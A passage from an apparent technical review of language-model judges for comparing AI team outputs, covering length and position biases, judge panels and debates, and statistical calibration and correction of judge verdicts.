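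The gain also depended on whether the model writing the answers used extended reasoning. On the same questions with 16 candidates, DeepSeek's first choice raised accuracy from 20.28% to 57.73% when Mimo answered without extended reasoning, but only from 61.83% to 64.79% when Mimo used it. One possible reason is that the judge solved the questions itself. In a separate test on 713 difficult sets, it ranked correct candidates above wrong ones almost as reliably from the bare answers (65.4%) as from the answers with reasoning (68.4%), which suggests that it relied little on the candidates' arguments.

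Ji and colleagues also tested a committee of agents that discussed their answers. Five agents answered 2,450 medical questions, read one another's answers and revised their own, and then a final judge chose an answer. They ran the whole process three times. The committee was right 42.20% of the time, compared with 41.06% for a vote among five independent answers, and it used more than twice as much text. In many of the committee's failures, at least one agent had started with the correct answer. When the most popular initial answer was wrong but another agent had the right one, the committee still gave the popular wrong answer 73% of the time.

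The experiment by Ji and colleagues gives much stronger evidence than the one by Maryanskyy and colleagues that judge selection can improve a team's answer, because it scores answers against a key that is independent of the judge's taste. But it used multiple-choice questions, where several agents can give the same answer and its frequency can be combined with the judge's ranking. Maryanskyy and colleagues used open-ended tasks, where no two texts match, so the agents have to vote on quality and there is no such frequency to use. The same is true of any essay or policy plan.

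### What repeated selection adds

A biased judge has only limited influence through a single selection. Suppose quality and length are independent and normally distributed, each measured in standard deviations. The judge scores each text as quality plus 0.5 times length and keeps the higher-scoring of two.

1. The scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so their standard deviation is 1.118.
2. The higher of two normal values is on average 0.564 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is 0.631 above average.
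3. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance, so it contributes 80% of that gain, or 0.50 standard deviations of quality.
4. Length contributes the remaining 0.126. Each standard deviation of length is worth only 0.5 in the score, so the winner is 0.25 standard deviations longer.

Selection by a judge that ignored length would raise quality by 0.56 standard deviations, so the bias reduces quality only slightly in one round. If the standard deviation of length is 200 words, the winner is about 50 words longer than average. But if each round's texts are variations on the previous winner, and vary as much as before, ten rounds add about 500 words.

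The effect gets stronger when quality stops varying. Perhaps every team now finds the backup job, and the reports differ mainly in how much they write. The judge then has less quality to reward, and length decides more of its choices:

| Standard deviation of quality | Quality gained per round | Length gained per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

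All gains are in the original standard deviations. The judge's bias is the same in every row, but the selection pressure on length more than doubles. In practice, longer texts may also be better, or a word limit may stop the growth. But a bias that seems harmless in a single comparison can still affect what a system produces when it repeats the comparison many times.

### Prompts that evolve by winning debates

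*Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses judged comparisons to improve a model's instructions. Its method, DEEVO, starts with ten prompts and pairs them at random. A model answers the same task with each prompt in a pair, two agents debate which answer is better, and a judge picks the winner. A model then reads the debate and combines the strengths of both prompts into a new one, which is sometimes edited further. After five rounds, DEEVO selects the prompt with the highest Elo rating.

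The debate's outcome determines which prompts gain rating points, and the model uses the debaters' arguments to write the next generation of prompts. If debaters praise an answer for its structure, the next prompt may explicitly require more of it, which increases structure faster than chance variation would. In the published example, debaters repeatedly praise structured format and comprehensive analysis in a customer-service task. The final prompt for that task requires seven labelled sections, including a justification and talking points.

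This looks like selection for longer answers, but Nair and colleagues don't report how length changed. The edits can also remove redundant instructions, which counteracts growth in length. Measuring the length of the prompts and answers in every round would show which effect was stronger.

The method did improve some results that the judge couldn't influence. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the final prompts reached 83.7% accuracy on the customer-service task, compared with 68.5% when the model received the task directly and 77.3% for the best rival method. On a navigation task, the method and its best rival were nearly equal. On writing, roleplay and humanities questions, the evolved prompts beat those of the same rival in 76% to 82% of comparisons using the same model. A language-model judge scored these comparisons, so an evaluator can't tell how much of the lead comes from features that judges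 generally like.

Elo ratings were only weakly correlated with correct answers (0.137 and 0.156). They accounted for about 2% of the variation in correctness, although a rating can't be expected to predict success on single questions well. The researchers also cite the rise in ratings over the five rounds, but this is weak evidence of improvement because every match moves points from the loser to the winner, and the method then tends to discard the losers. The survivors' average rating would tend to rise even if all the prompts were equally good and the judge chose winners at random.

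### A model trained on its own verdicts

Training can make selection pressure stronger, because it changes the model that writes every later answer. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma-4 model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, each from five ethical viewpoints. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if the two orders gave contradictory verdicts, and the answers that did best earned the highest reward.

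The model's own judgement favoured longer answers. The researchers expected this and lowered the score of any answer that was long for its group of eight, which almost exactly cancelled the preference. The average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training.

The penalty failed because it compared answers only with others in the same group. A 900-word answer loses points if the rest have about 800 words, but if all eight grow by 300 words, their relative lengths and penalties stay the same. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues therefore don't attribute the growth to a direct reward for length. The training favoured a firm style with more words such as "must" and "should", and answers in that style tended to be longer. The training acted directly only on the visible answers, and the model's private reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words. Answer and reasoning together grew by only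 about 15%, so some text may have moved from the reasoning to the answer.

A team trained on judged transcripts could drift in the same way. If all its transcripts grew longer together, a penalty based on the group average would stay constant. Comparing each transcript with a fixed length from before training would penalise the growth, but it could also penalise discussions that had become longer for good reason.

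The model also became more consistent without becoming more accurate. On ambiguous moral choices, the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers reversed the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. On a separate test that asked for the moral of a fable, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The share of replies in which the model accepted a questionable framing from the user rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.5%. Two further training runs, one with different dilemmas and one that also trained the private reasoning, again made the model more consistent but not more accurate. The researchers ran each version only once, on a small model.

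After training, the model gave firmer, more consistent moral verdicts, but its judging became more sensitive to order. Swapping two human-written arguments reversed its preference on 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. An evaluator who looked only at the moral verdicts would have missed this change in the judge that supplied the reward.

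## Panels of judges and judges that debate

An evaluator who doubts a single judge can ask several. In this section the judge is a group of models, whatever it is judging, so a panel might compare two teams, two lone agents or two short answers. Such groups reach a verdict in three main ways:

- Independent voting: each judge reads the material alone, and the evaluator averages the scores or counts the votes.
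- Meta-judging: several judges give verdicts alone, then one more model reads those verdicts and decides.
- Debate: the judges read one another's verdicts and reasons, reply, and may revise their own verdicts before the final decision.

The members of Auto-Arena's committee hold a short debate in which they vote, read each other's reasons and vote again. The three judges in the selection experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues voted independently.

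### What averaging removes

Suppose five judges each score how much better team X's diagnosis of the crash is than team Y's. Some scores will be too high and others too low, so the average is usually closer to the truth than a single score. How much closer depends on *r*, the correlation between any two judges' errors. If *n* judges are equally accurate, the variance of their average error is one judge's variance multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The panel is therefore as precise as this many independent judges:

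**effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

Five judges with *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.7 judges with *r* = 0. Enlarging the panel soon adds little, since twenty judges with *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.9, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2.

The formula covers only errors that vary from one comparison to the next. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every judge shares. If X and Y are equally good and each of five judges adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the longer record, the average is still 0.4. A majority vote amplifies the bias. One such judge picks the longer record 60% of the time, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time, and a majority of 21 about 82%, assuming the judges' errors are otherwise independent. Biases cancel only when they point in different directions, for example when one judge leans towards the first slot and another leans equally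 towards the second. This is the best reason to mix model families on a panel.

Asking the same judge several times is the simplest kind of panel and probably the weakest. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts from single judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. The correlation between errors in a judge's repeated verdicts was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. At these correlations, five Qwen3 verdicts are worth at most about 1.05 independent ones, and five MiniMax verdicts are worth 1.3 to 1.4.

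These figures are rough because the formula describes averages, not majority votes. For votes, Yang and colleagues use a statistical model that accounts for the correlation. In this model, if each of five judges is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time when errors are independent but only 82% when *r* = 0.5. The model predicted the accuracy of the repeated-verdict panels on LLMBar with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points when the researchers assumed independence.

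The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five, a gain of about eight pairs. If the five votes had been independent, accuracy would have fallen to about 43%, because the judge was wrong more often than right and majority voting makes the more frequent outcome more likely. Panels of different models were less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors had been independent.

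An evaluator can't find *r* by measuring how often judges agree, because two judges who always agree might both be perfect or might share the same bias. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, which tests a research system called InsightAgents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82.0% of 150 comparisons, while human annotators agreed with each other on 44.0% and with each of the models on about 64%. Direct contradictions occurred in 10% or less of comparisons for every pairing, so most disagreements were between a preference and a tie. The models' high agreement could come from shared taste, less noise or a similar readiness to call ties. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, accuracy estimates from the judges' consensus differed most from the official scores on the "Quality" criterion, which concerns whether a speaker's claims are true and supported.

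### Reporting each judge separately

A panel's average can hide a judge that disagrees with the rest, as it did in the selection experiment. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, show how to report a panel more openly. Their experiment also used actual teams, one hierarchical and one flat, each with five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager). For each of 43 laptops, each team wrote one business report from the specifications and customer reviews. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice in the hierarchical team, but could only comment in the flat team.

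Five models filled the roles at random, with the same assignment for both teams on each laptop. The same five models then scored every report from 1 to 5 on clarity and utility. A judge might therefore have scored its own model's writing, but that model wrote both reports on the laptop, so a simple preference for its own text would largely cancel out. The reports were also almost equally long, averaging 1,036 words for the flat teams and 1,046 for the hierarchical ones.

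The flat teams scored 0.094 points higher on both measures. Agachan and colleagues give each judge's own result and then repeat the analysis with that judge left out. A positive number favours the flat team:

| Judge | Clarity, this judge alone | Clarity, other four judges | Utility, this judge alone | Utility, other four judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.039 | 0.125 (p = 0.012) | 0.091 | 0.093 (p = 0.016) |
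| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.148 | 0.078 (p = 0.055) | 0.120 | 0.086 (p = 0.007) |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.179 | 0.071 (p = 0.083) | 0.046 | 0.104 (p = 0.015) |
| GLM-5 | 0.148 | 0.078 (p = 0.076) | 0.116 | 0.087 (p = 0.008) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.026 | 0.109 (p = 0.026) | 0.090 | 0.093 (p = 0.016) |
| All five | | 0.094 (p = 0.030) | | 0.094 (p = 0.009) |

The result for utility doesn't depend on any one judge. All five favour the flat team, and every panel of four gives a similar difference. The result for clarity is less robust, since GPT-5.4 leans the other way and removing any one of Gemini, Qwen or GLM makes the difference statistically insignificant. The estimate never changes direction, though, and a p-value of 0.055 is only slightly weaker evidence than one of 0.030.

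GPT-5.4 was also much stricter than the other judges, with an average score of 3.86, while their averages ranged from 4.44 to 4.68. This barely affects the comparison between teams, because a judge that marks both reports down equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. It would matter if some judges had scored only one team's reports.

Leaving out one judge at a time can't reveal a bias that all five share. For example, all five might penalise hedging even when the uncertainty is justified. The hierarchical teams' final reports had 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than the flat teams' reports. The extra hedging came from revision, since the first drafts had about as much as the flat teams' reports. The researchers only counted hedging words, so we can't tell whether the hedging was justified caution or evasion. Checking the laptops' specifications doesn't help,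 because 85 of the 86 reports stated them all correctly.

Two people compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written which. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 comparisons. One person preferred it in 14 of 20 and the other in 7 of 19. That is too little evidence to confirm or contradict the panel.

The judges' score differences had an average correlation of 0.29, but part of that may come from real differences in quality that several judges noticed. If 0.29 were the correlation of their errors, the panel would be worth 2.3 independent judges.

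### Giving more weight to reliable judges

Averaging gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. With human labels, an evaluator could weight each judge by its accuracy. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate the weights without labels, by adding one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

**log-odds that judge k prefers X to Y = (quality of X − quality of Y) / σₖ**

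A small σ means that the judge responds strongly to differences in quality. If X is better by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 gives it an 88% chance of being better, while a judge with σ = 2 gives it 62%. The method has three steps:

1. Each judge compares every pair of texts in both orders, and the evaluator averages the probabilities to reduce position bias.
2. A computer searches for the quality of every text and the σ of every judge that together best predict all the judges' probabilities.
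3. The estimated qualities give the ranking. Judges with a small σ have more influence on it.

This works without labels because an erratic judge's verdicts don't fit any single ranking. The judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Qian and colleagues call this a cycle and count how often it occurs among sets of three texts.

They tested the method with eight open models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters as judges, which compared summaries of 100 news articles. The ranking's average correlation with human scores was 0.452 when the researchers averaged the judges' probabilities, 0.494 with a Bradley–Terry model that treated all judges alike, and 0.505 with a separate σ for each judge. Using human scores to rescale each judge's probabilities gave 0.502, so the method did no worse without human labels here.

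The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached a correlation of 0.504 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so combining eight judges with estimated weights was no better in practice than using the best one alone. Combining them is still useful when the evaluator doesn't know which judge is best, since the weakest judge's correlation was below 0.2.

The estimated weights measure consistency more than accuracy. Across the eight judges, 1/σ correlated at 0.90 with freedom from cycles and at 0.72 with agreement with people. Consistent judges are often accurate, but a judge that always preferred the longer text would never produce a cycle and could receive a high weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges are consistent and share a bias, the bias can remain in the final ranking. No method that uses only the judges' verdicts can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct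 one.

The method also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible verdicts, which many commercial services don't provide. A cycle requires at least three items, so a comparison of only two teams can't contain one. The weights would then depend on how extreme each judge's probabilities are and how well they match the other judges', which is weaker evidence of reliability.

### What happens when judges read each other's verdicts

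In 2023, Chan and colleagues built ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss a text before judging it, to make automatic evaluation work more like a group of people. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of ChatEval's arrangements to test whether discussion reduces bias. A judge scores two answers. A critic, whose prompt encourages it to disagree, then criticises the verdict and gives its own assessment. The judge keeps or revises its scores, and its verdict after three rounds is final.

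The researchers compared this debate with a meta-judge that reads the verdicts of two to four judges in random order. In one version the meta-judge selects the best verdict, and in the other it writes a new one. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They judged 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from the CALM-Alignment data set.

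To measure each bias, the researchers changed something in the prompt and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. For bandwagon bias, the tendency to side with a majority, they added a sentence claiming that most people preferred one of the answers. The table shows the average change in this consistency, in percentage points, relative to a single judge:

| Bias | Change to the prompt | After one round of debate | With a meta-judge |
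|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the two answers | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Verbosity | Lengthen the second answer | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Bandwagon | Say that most people prefer one answer | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Chain of thought | Ask for reasoning before the verdict | −11.1 | −2.0 |

All four falls in position consistency after the first round of debate were statistically significant, and consistency barely recovered in later rounds. When DeepSeek-V3 debated the MT-Bench answers with a copy of itself, its position consistency fell from 82.1% to 71.5% in the first round and was 71.7% after the third. The size of the fall depended heavily on which model was the critic. On the same answers, the Qwen judge's position consistency fell from 77.2% to 75.4% with Llama as the critic, but to 59.4% with DeepSeek-V3.

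Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Their measurements show that it makes verdicts less stable, but some of the change may be noise. A debate is a long exchange, and a small change to the prompt can alter the first criticism and everything after it. A critic told to disagree makes a reversed verdict more likely. The researchers didn't report a control that repeated each debate with an equivalent prompt, such as one with slightly different wording. If that also reduced consistency by eight or nine points, most of the apparent amplification would be instability.

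Knowing the direction of the changes would also help, because consistency falls whether the verdict moves towards the longer answer or away from it. In the last row of the table, neither direction is wrong in itself, because a judge that changes its verdict after reasoning about the question may have corrected a mistake.

The meta-judge was much more stable. Its average consistency was only 1.4 points below a single judge's, and the difference was no longer significant when it read three or four verdicts. When four judges supplied the verdicts and the meta-judge wrote its own, position consistency rose by 2.7 points, but this was only just significant (p = 0.046) and was one of 24 such tests. Overall, writing a new verdict was not reliably better than selecting one (p = 0.076).

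The results on bandwagon bias are the most worrying for meta-judging. The false sentence described the opinion of people outside the panel, but a meta-judge also sees a real majority whenever three of four judges agree. The experiment doesn't separate the influence of that majority from that of the judges' arguments.

### Adding a judge without position bias

The same study then added an agent called PINE to both arrangements. PINE changes how a model handles attention and word positions, so that it processes the two answers the same way whichever comes first. The researchers applied it to an older model, Qwen1.5-32B.

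Using PINE as the critic made the judge's verdicts more consistent with every round. GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on MT-Bench rose from 81.7% after one round to 83.1% after three. It was 79.3% when GPT-4o-mini judged alone and 64.8% after three rounds with a copy of itself as the critic. Llama 3.3 70B benefited less. After three rounds with PINE, its consistency was 82.1% on MT-Bench, up from 81.4% alone, but 78.8% on CALM-Alignment, down from 82.3% alone.

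PINE had little effect when a meta-judge read its verdict alongside the others, because the meta-judge chose PINE's verdict less often than it would have by chance. This is possibly because the older model wrote less convincing explanations, so its freedom from position bias didn't make the meta-judge more likely to choose its verdict.

The improvement with PINE as the critic is evidence that the judge's verdicts became more consistent, but not that they became more accurate. A critic that always argued for the shorter answer would also make the verdicts more consistent, because it would support the same answer whichever came first.

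### When the judges agree on the wrong score

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion brings judges' assessments closer to people's, which consistency alone can't show. The study used six models, 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles. People had scored every text from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The models also scored one text at a time, so the results bear only indirectly on pairwise comparison.

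In the main debate, one copy of a model acted as a strict judge and another as a lenient one. They scored the text, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their scores over four more rounds. The result was the average of their final scores. In the other arrangements, one judge worked alone, two judges debated with identical neutral instructions, or the strict and lenient judges saw each other's reasons with all numbers hidden.

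RMSE measures the typical distance between the model's score and the human one, so lower is better. For the Spearman correlation with human scores, higher is better.

| Arrangement | Essays: average score | Essays: RMSE | Essays: correlation | Summaries: average score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | | | 4.29 | | |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
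| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Neutral debate | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict–lenient debate | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict–lenient debate, numbers hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

On average, the single judge's rankings were closest to people's on both tasks. Its RMSE was also lower than that of any debate, though the lenient judge alone had an even lower one. The lenient judge's lower error may just reflect generous human scores, since a judge that gives high marks will be close to them even if it distinguishes poorly between texts.

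The strict judge had more influence on the debate than the lenient one. Averaging their separate scores for the essays would have given about 3.15, but the score after debate was 2.90, further from the human average. The same happened with the summaries, where the average of the separate scores was 3.95 and the score after debate was 3.83.

Song and colleagues also report that the lenient instructions had only about a tenth as much effect as the strict ones. They measured both effects from human scores, but the single judge was already stricter than people. Measured from the single judge's scores, the two effects were about equal on summaries, where the lenient instructions raised scores by 0.29 and the strict ones lowered them by 0.26. On essays, the strict instructions had a larger effect, lowering scores by 0.61, while the lenient ones raised them by 0.23.

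The judges could agree and still be inaccurate. With Qwen3.5-27B, the strict and lenient judges' final scores for the essays differed by only 0.002 on average, but they averaged 2.32, more than a point below the human average. When the judges couldn't see each other's scores, they ended up further apart and the results were worse on average, so copying scores is unlikely to be the main problem.

An engineer comparing two teams would care more about the correlation than the RMSE, because a panel that lowers every score by half a point still ranks the teams correctly. The RMSE results support Song and colleagues' conclusion that the opposing roles caused most of the damage, since the neutral debate came much closer to the single judge. On essays, however, the neutral debate lost about two-thirds as much correlation as the strict–lenient debate, compared with less than a quarter as much on summaries.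 Discussion itself may therefore make a ranking worse, even without assigned roles.

### Task, model or protocol

Some evidence favours debate. Auto-Arena's ranking agreed better with human votes when its judges discussed their verdicts. Yang and colleagues found much larger gains on LLMBar when they paired judges of different strength. Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts were 31.7 percentage points more accurate after it debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1 than before. Qwen3-4B gained 24.3 points with the same partner and reached 89.7% accuracy.

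But GLM-5.1 was right 90.0% of the time on its own, so the evaluator could have used it alone, without the debate. The software also counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and the researchers didn't record how often this happened. If the weaker model's later replies were easier for the software to read, its accuracy could have risen without any persuasion. Pairs of judges from the same family, or of two top judges, gained 0.5 to 5 points.

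The protocol is the best-supported explanation for the conflicting results, because *Beyond Consensus* changed it while keeping the texts and models the same. The two studies with the most negative findings both assigned opposing roles, which Auto-Arena's judges did not have.

Whether debate helps also depends on the model. Qwen3.5-27B agreed better with people after a neutral debate than on its own, on both tasks and by both measures. GPT-4o-mini did far worse after the strict–lenient debate, and its correlation on essays fell from 0.516 to 0.315. Song and colleagues also tried four combinations that gave the roles to two different models, but none had a lower RMSE than the best single judge.

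It is less clear whether the task matters. Debate may plausibly help more when a judge can point to a checkable mistake, such as a false claim about the disk logs, than when two judges disagree about how well an essay reads. But essays and summaries can't test this, and the studies where debate did better used different models and protocols as well as different tasks. They also measured success differently. Auto-Arena measured agreement on a ranking, which can improve while individual verdicts remain unstable.

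A fair test would give the same judges both kinds of task, with neutral and opposing roles, and compare each debate with an equal number of independent verdicts and with the strongest judge alone. Until someone runs such a test, an evaluator comparing two teams has more reason to start with independent votes from different model families. Those votes show where the judges disagree before discussion changes their verdicts, and the evaluator can still hold a debate afterwards on the pairs they disagree about.

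## Checking and correcting a judge against people and known answers

Independent votes show where judges disagree, but not which of them is right. To find that out, an evaluator has to compare their verdicts with gold labels from people or from tasks with known answers. Researchers use the word calibration for three different ways of matching a judge to such labels:

- Stated confidence that matches accuracy: if the judge says it is 90% sure on each of 100 pairs, it should be right on about 90 of them.
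- Verdicts corrected for known biases: if the judge puts team A ahead too often, the evaluator lowers A's total by the right amount.
- Scores fitted to human ones: if the judge gives reports 5 out of 10 where people give 8, the evaluator rescales its scores.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A judge that is right on 60% of pairs and always says it is 60% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the evaluator decide which verdicts to check. A corrected total can be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. And a judge's scores can have the same average and spread as people's but rank the teams differently.

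### Consistency without agreement

A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders may still be uncalibrated in all three senses. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues provide a small example in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026). They studied stories that models wrote after receiving all their instructions at once or one at a time. To check automatic judging, they had a language model compare 30 pairs of stories in both orders and one human reader judge each pair.

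| Criterion | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement with the reader | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instructions | 76.7% | 63.3% | 0.544 |
| Writing quality | 83.3% | 40.0% | 0.078 |

The judge was more consistent on writing quality than on instructions, but it agreed with the readers much less. It agreed with them on 12 of the 30 pairs (40%), and with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The readers' own judgments may also be unreliable. In a separate study of 50 other pairs, Singh and colleagues had three people score every story, and the reliability of their scores was between 0.04 and 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second reader might have disagreed with the first as often as the judge did. The result is weak evidence that the judge was bad at assessing stories, but it shows why high swap consistency can't replace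 a comparison with people.

### Choosing the more successful conversation

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) is the published test that comes closest to comparing two team discussions. It uses CANDOR, a set of 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers who were told to talk for at least 25 minutes. Afterwards, the participants answered survey questions, such as how much they had enjoyed the conversation. The researchers combined the answers into a success score from 0 to 1, which they could calculate for 1,636 of the conversations.

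Four models judged the conversations in two ways. They either scored each one separately from 0 to 10, or read two and picked the more successful. One test used 1,000 pairs whose success scores differed by more than 0.1. An easier one matched each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful, in both orders. These are the accuracies when the judges worked from transcripts, using the best prompt for each:

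| Judge | General pairs, scored separately | General pairs, compared directly | Easy pairs, scored separately | Easy pairs, compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 66.4% | 52.2% | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 63.5% | 50.0% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 59.8% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Always choosing the longer transcript | 61.3% | 61.3% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

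Qwen2.5 could usually tell a good conversation from a bad one when it scored them separately, but it did little better than guessing when it compared them directly. Both Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 picked the first conversation in about 90% of direct comparisons. At that rate, judging each pair in both orders would reveal the bias but produce contradictory verdicts for at least 80% of pairs, leaving few usable ones.

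The conversations average 34 minutes, or about 5,000 words at 150 words a minute, so this study is the best available evidence that direct comparison can fail on long transcripts. But the two larger judges did as well or better with direct comparison. All four judges are fairly small open models, so the study doesn't show how current frontier models would do.

The last row of the table shows that a judge that simply picked the conversation with more words would have been right on 83% of the easy pairs, probably because people who enjoyed talking to each other kept going. The opposite rule worked on a second data set, in which Züfle and colleagues collected 200 phone-style conversations where a person booked or changed a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. Picking the shorter conversation matched the majority of human raters on which agent had handled the task better 65.0%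 of the time, compared with 64.7% for the best judge. Individual raters agreed with the others 84.2% of the time. A length bias could therefore raise a judge's measured accuracy on one set of conversations and lower it on the other.

The researchers also fitted the judges' scores to the human ones. A new judge scores an anchor set of 32 selected CANDOR conversations, and the evaluator then shifts and rescales its scores to match the average and spread of the human scores. The human scores for the anchor set average 7.85 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.94. If a judge's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a score of 7 is one standard deviation above its average and becomes 8.79.

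Stretching and shifting the scores put different judges on a similar scale, even for the flight conversations, which weren't used in the fitting. The average distance between the judges' score distributions on those conversations fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But this calibration can't change how a judge ranks the conversations, so the calibrated judges were no better at choosing between two of them. Even a judge that scored at random would match the human distribution after calibration.

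The fitted scores also exaggerate differences when the judge's scores correlate weakly with human scores. The strongest correlation between a judge's scores and the human scores was 0.32. At a correlation of about 0.3, a conversation that the judge scores one standard deviation above average should be only about 0.3 standard deviations above average in human scores, so the best guess for its human score is about 8.1 instead of the fitted 8.79.

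### Correcting a win rate for known errors

When the evaluator wants a win rate, a simple calculation can remove the bias if the judge's error rates are known. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time when team A's work is better and 70% of the time when team B's is better. It reports A ahead in 55% of comparisons. Let *s* be the true share in which A is better. The judge's verdicts for A come from two sources:

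- It correctly chooses A in 80% of the cases where A is better, which contributes 0.8*s*.
- It wrongly chooses A in 30% of the cases where B is better, which contributes 0.3(1 − *s*).

These add up to the reported share:

**0.55 = 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.5s**

So *s* = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, and the teams are equally good. In general:

**true share = (reported share + accuracy when B is better − 1) ÷ (accuracy when A is better + accuracy when B is better − 1)**

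Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). This judge reports 60% when the true share is 60%, but 55% when it is 50% and 70% when it is 80%. It moves every share halfway towards 60%, so its figure for team A is too high when the true share is below 60% and too low when it is above.

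The denominator, 0.5 in the example, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs, including errors in the judge's estimated error rates, which the evaluator has to calculate from a limited number of labels.

Suppose people label 200 pairs, 100 won by each team, to estimate the two accuracies, and the judge then compares another 1,000 pairs. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 points on the corrected share, so A's true share could be anywhere from 37% to 63%. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge would only reduce the margin to about 12 points, because the 200 labels limit how well the evaluator knows the error rates.

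If those 200 pairs are a random sample of the comparisons, the evaluator could instead count how often people preferred A. The margin would be about 7 points, half as wide as with the judge. The classical correction is useful when the judge is accurate or when the error rates come from labels that the evaluator already has.

### Using the labels to adjust the judge's total

Prediction-powered inference gets more out of the same 200 labels. It begins with the human result and uses the judge to correct for luck in which pairs people labelled. Suppose the results are as follows:

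1. People prefer A in 48% of the 200 labelled pairs.
2. The judge prefers A in 53% of those same pairs.
3. The judge prefers A in 55% of the other 1,000 pairs.

The judge's figure is 2 points higher on the larger set, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to include slightly too few wins for A. Adding the 2 points to the human result gives 50%. The judge's bias towards A cancels out because it affects both of its figures equally.

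A weak judge's 2-point difference could itself be luck. A newer version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, written λ:

**estimate = human share on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's share on the other pairs − judge's share on labelled pairs)**

With λ = 0, the evaluator ignores the judge. For the judge in the example, the most precise estimate is 48.8%, with a λ of about 0.42. The margins below are calculated for equally good teams, with 200 labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

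| Method | Margin with a judge right 80% and 70% of the time | Margin with a judge right 95% of the time for both teams |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Classical correction | ±13.4 points | ±4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±7.6 points | ±4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±6.2 points | ±4.0 points |

With the weaker judge, 1,000 automatic verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 53 more human labels would. That may be useful, since human labels are expensive, but the verdicts are far from replacing them. With the stronger judge, 1,000 verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 415 more human labels would.

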